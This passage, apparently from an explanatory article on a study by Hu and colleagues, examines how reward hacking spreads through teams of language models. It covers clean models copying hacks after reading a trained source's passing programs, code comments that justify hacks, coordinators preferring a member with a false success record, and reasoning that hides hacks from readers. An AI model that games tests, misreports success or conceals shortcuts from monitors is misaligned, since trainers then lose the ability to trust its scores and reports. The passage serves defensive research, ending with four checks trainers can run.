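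The other members were clean models whose weights never changed. In one test, each read ten of the source's passing programs for other problems before writing its own. In another, members that had read the programs and failed at first could revise their code for up to eight rounds. In a third, the source wrote plans, and both it and the member could revise after a failure. With the Qwen source, the members hacked at these rates:

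| Member | After reading programs | While revising after a failure | With the source as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.9% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of programs, the second a share of the cases that began with a failure, and the third a share of problems. Still, they show that a single test can miss the hacking. Llama hardly ever copied the trick from the Qwen source's programs but often carried it out when a plan called for it, and GPT-5.5 used it mainly after failing. With a clean planner, no member hacked on more than 1% of problems.

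The sources learned the behavior through training. When Hu and colleagues left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning, the sources' programs led to hacks in at most 2.1% of submissions. But the clean members only read the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a whole team trains together. If those members also trained on the weak test, they would also earn reward for the hacks they copied successfully.

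### When the source leaves

Hu and colleagues also passed programs along a chain of clean members, each reading only the previous one's passing programs. Suppose a small share *x* of those programs are hacks. A member that reads *k* of them sees a hack with probability of about *kx*. If it then hacks with probability *θ*, and otherwise passes without a hack with probability *u*, the share in its own passing programs is about

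(*kθ*/*u*) × *x*.

Hacks spread if *kθ*/*u* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five examples and *θ* = 0.1, this ratio is 0.63 for a member that passes 80% of problems and 2.5 for one that passes 20%. Hacks therefore spread more easily on hard problems, because there are fewer good programs to copy.

Hu and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems it usually failed, when comments in the code justified the hack. Without such comments, the factor was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Adding correct programs helped, and the hacks died out once correct programs made up about 53% of the candidates for sharing.

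### Coordinators and reviewers

A false record of success can also bring the offending member more work. Hu and colleagues had coordinators choose among four members based on each member's earlier programs, record of passes, size and cost. In a matched comparison, several coordinators chose the offending member more often than its clean counterpart, although these coordinators didn't use the trick themselves. Some still preferred the offending member when they couldn't see size or cost.

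In another experiment, a clean member combined programs from the source and three clean teammates. The final program was almost never a hack if a clean teammate had also passed the weak test. Hacks got through most often when no clean teammate had passed it, especially when Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro combined the programs.

Code review reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When Hu and colleagues asked members to check whether their own programs really solved the problem, every member produced fewer hacks, but most still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed the weak test, so a trainer should hide that result from them. Even reviewers that caught nearly every hack rejected some correct programs.

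A reviewer can stop the spread without catching every hack. It multiplies the factor above by the share of hacks it accepts, divided by the share of other passing programs it accepts. If the factor is 3.40 and the reviewer accepts 90% of the other programs, it has to accept fewer than about 26% of the hacks to bring the factor below 1. These reviewers did not share the team's reward, so one that trains with the team could do worse.

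### Checking whether a higher score is real

A trainer can combine four checks, each of which misses something different:

1. **Hold out a measure.** Score the team regularly with a measure that plays no part in training or in choosing which version to keep. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the team may be hacking. This misses weaknesses that both measures share. Hu and colleagues' strict test used the same test cases as the weak one, so programs with the expected answers written into them passed both.

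2. **Audit high-scoring rollouts.** Examine what the best rollouts actually produced, along with any cluster of identical scores. This misses hacks with ordinary scores, so the trainer should add a random sample. If 1% of rollouts contain a hack, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one. Reading the members' reasoning is not enough. It hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen source's hacks and all of the Gemma source's.

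3. **Change incidental regularities.** Alter features that shouldn't matter, such as names, order or which option is unsafe, as in the test that exposed prompts that had bypassed querying. This misses shortcuts that don't depend on the altered feature. In Avalon-M1's compiler task, renaming variables and changing the spacing left a table of stored outputs working on all 518 test programs. Deeper rewrites made it fail on 98.6%. The trainer should also run an honest solution on the altered tasks, in case they are simply harder.

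4. **Score the use of a message.** Rerun the team without a message or review, and give credit only if the result gets worse. This removes the reward for padding and empty approvals, as well as for agreement that changes nothing. It misses messages that pass on a shortcut, because removing one of those also lowers the score. The comparison should therefore use the held-out measure.
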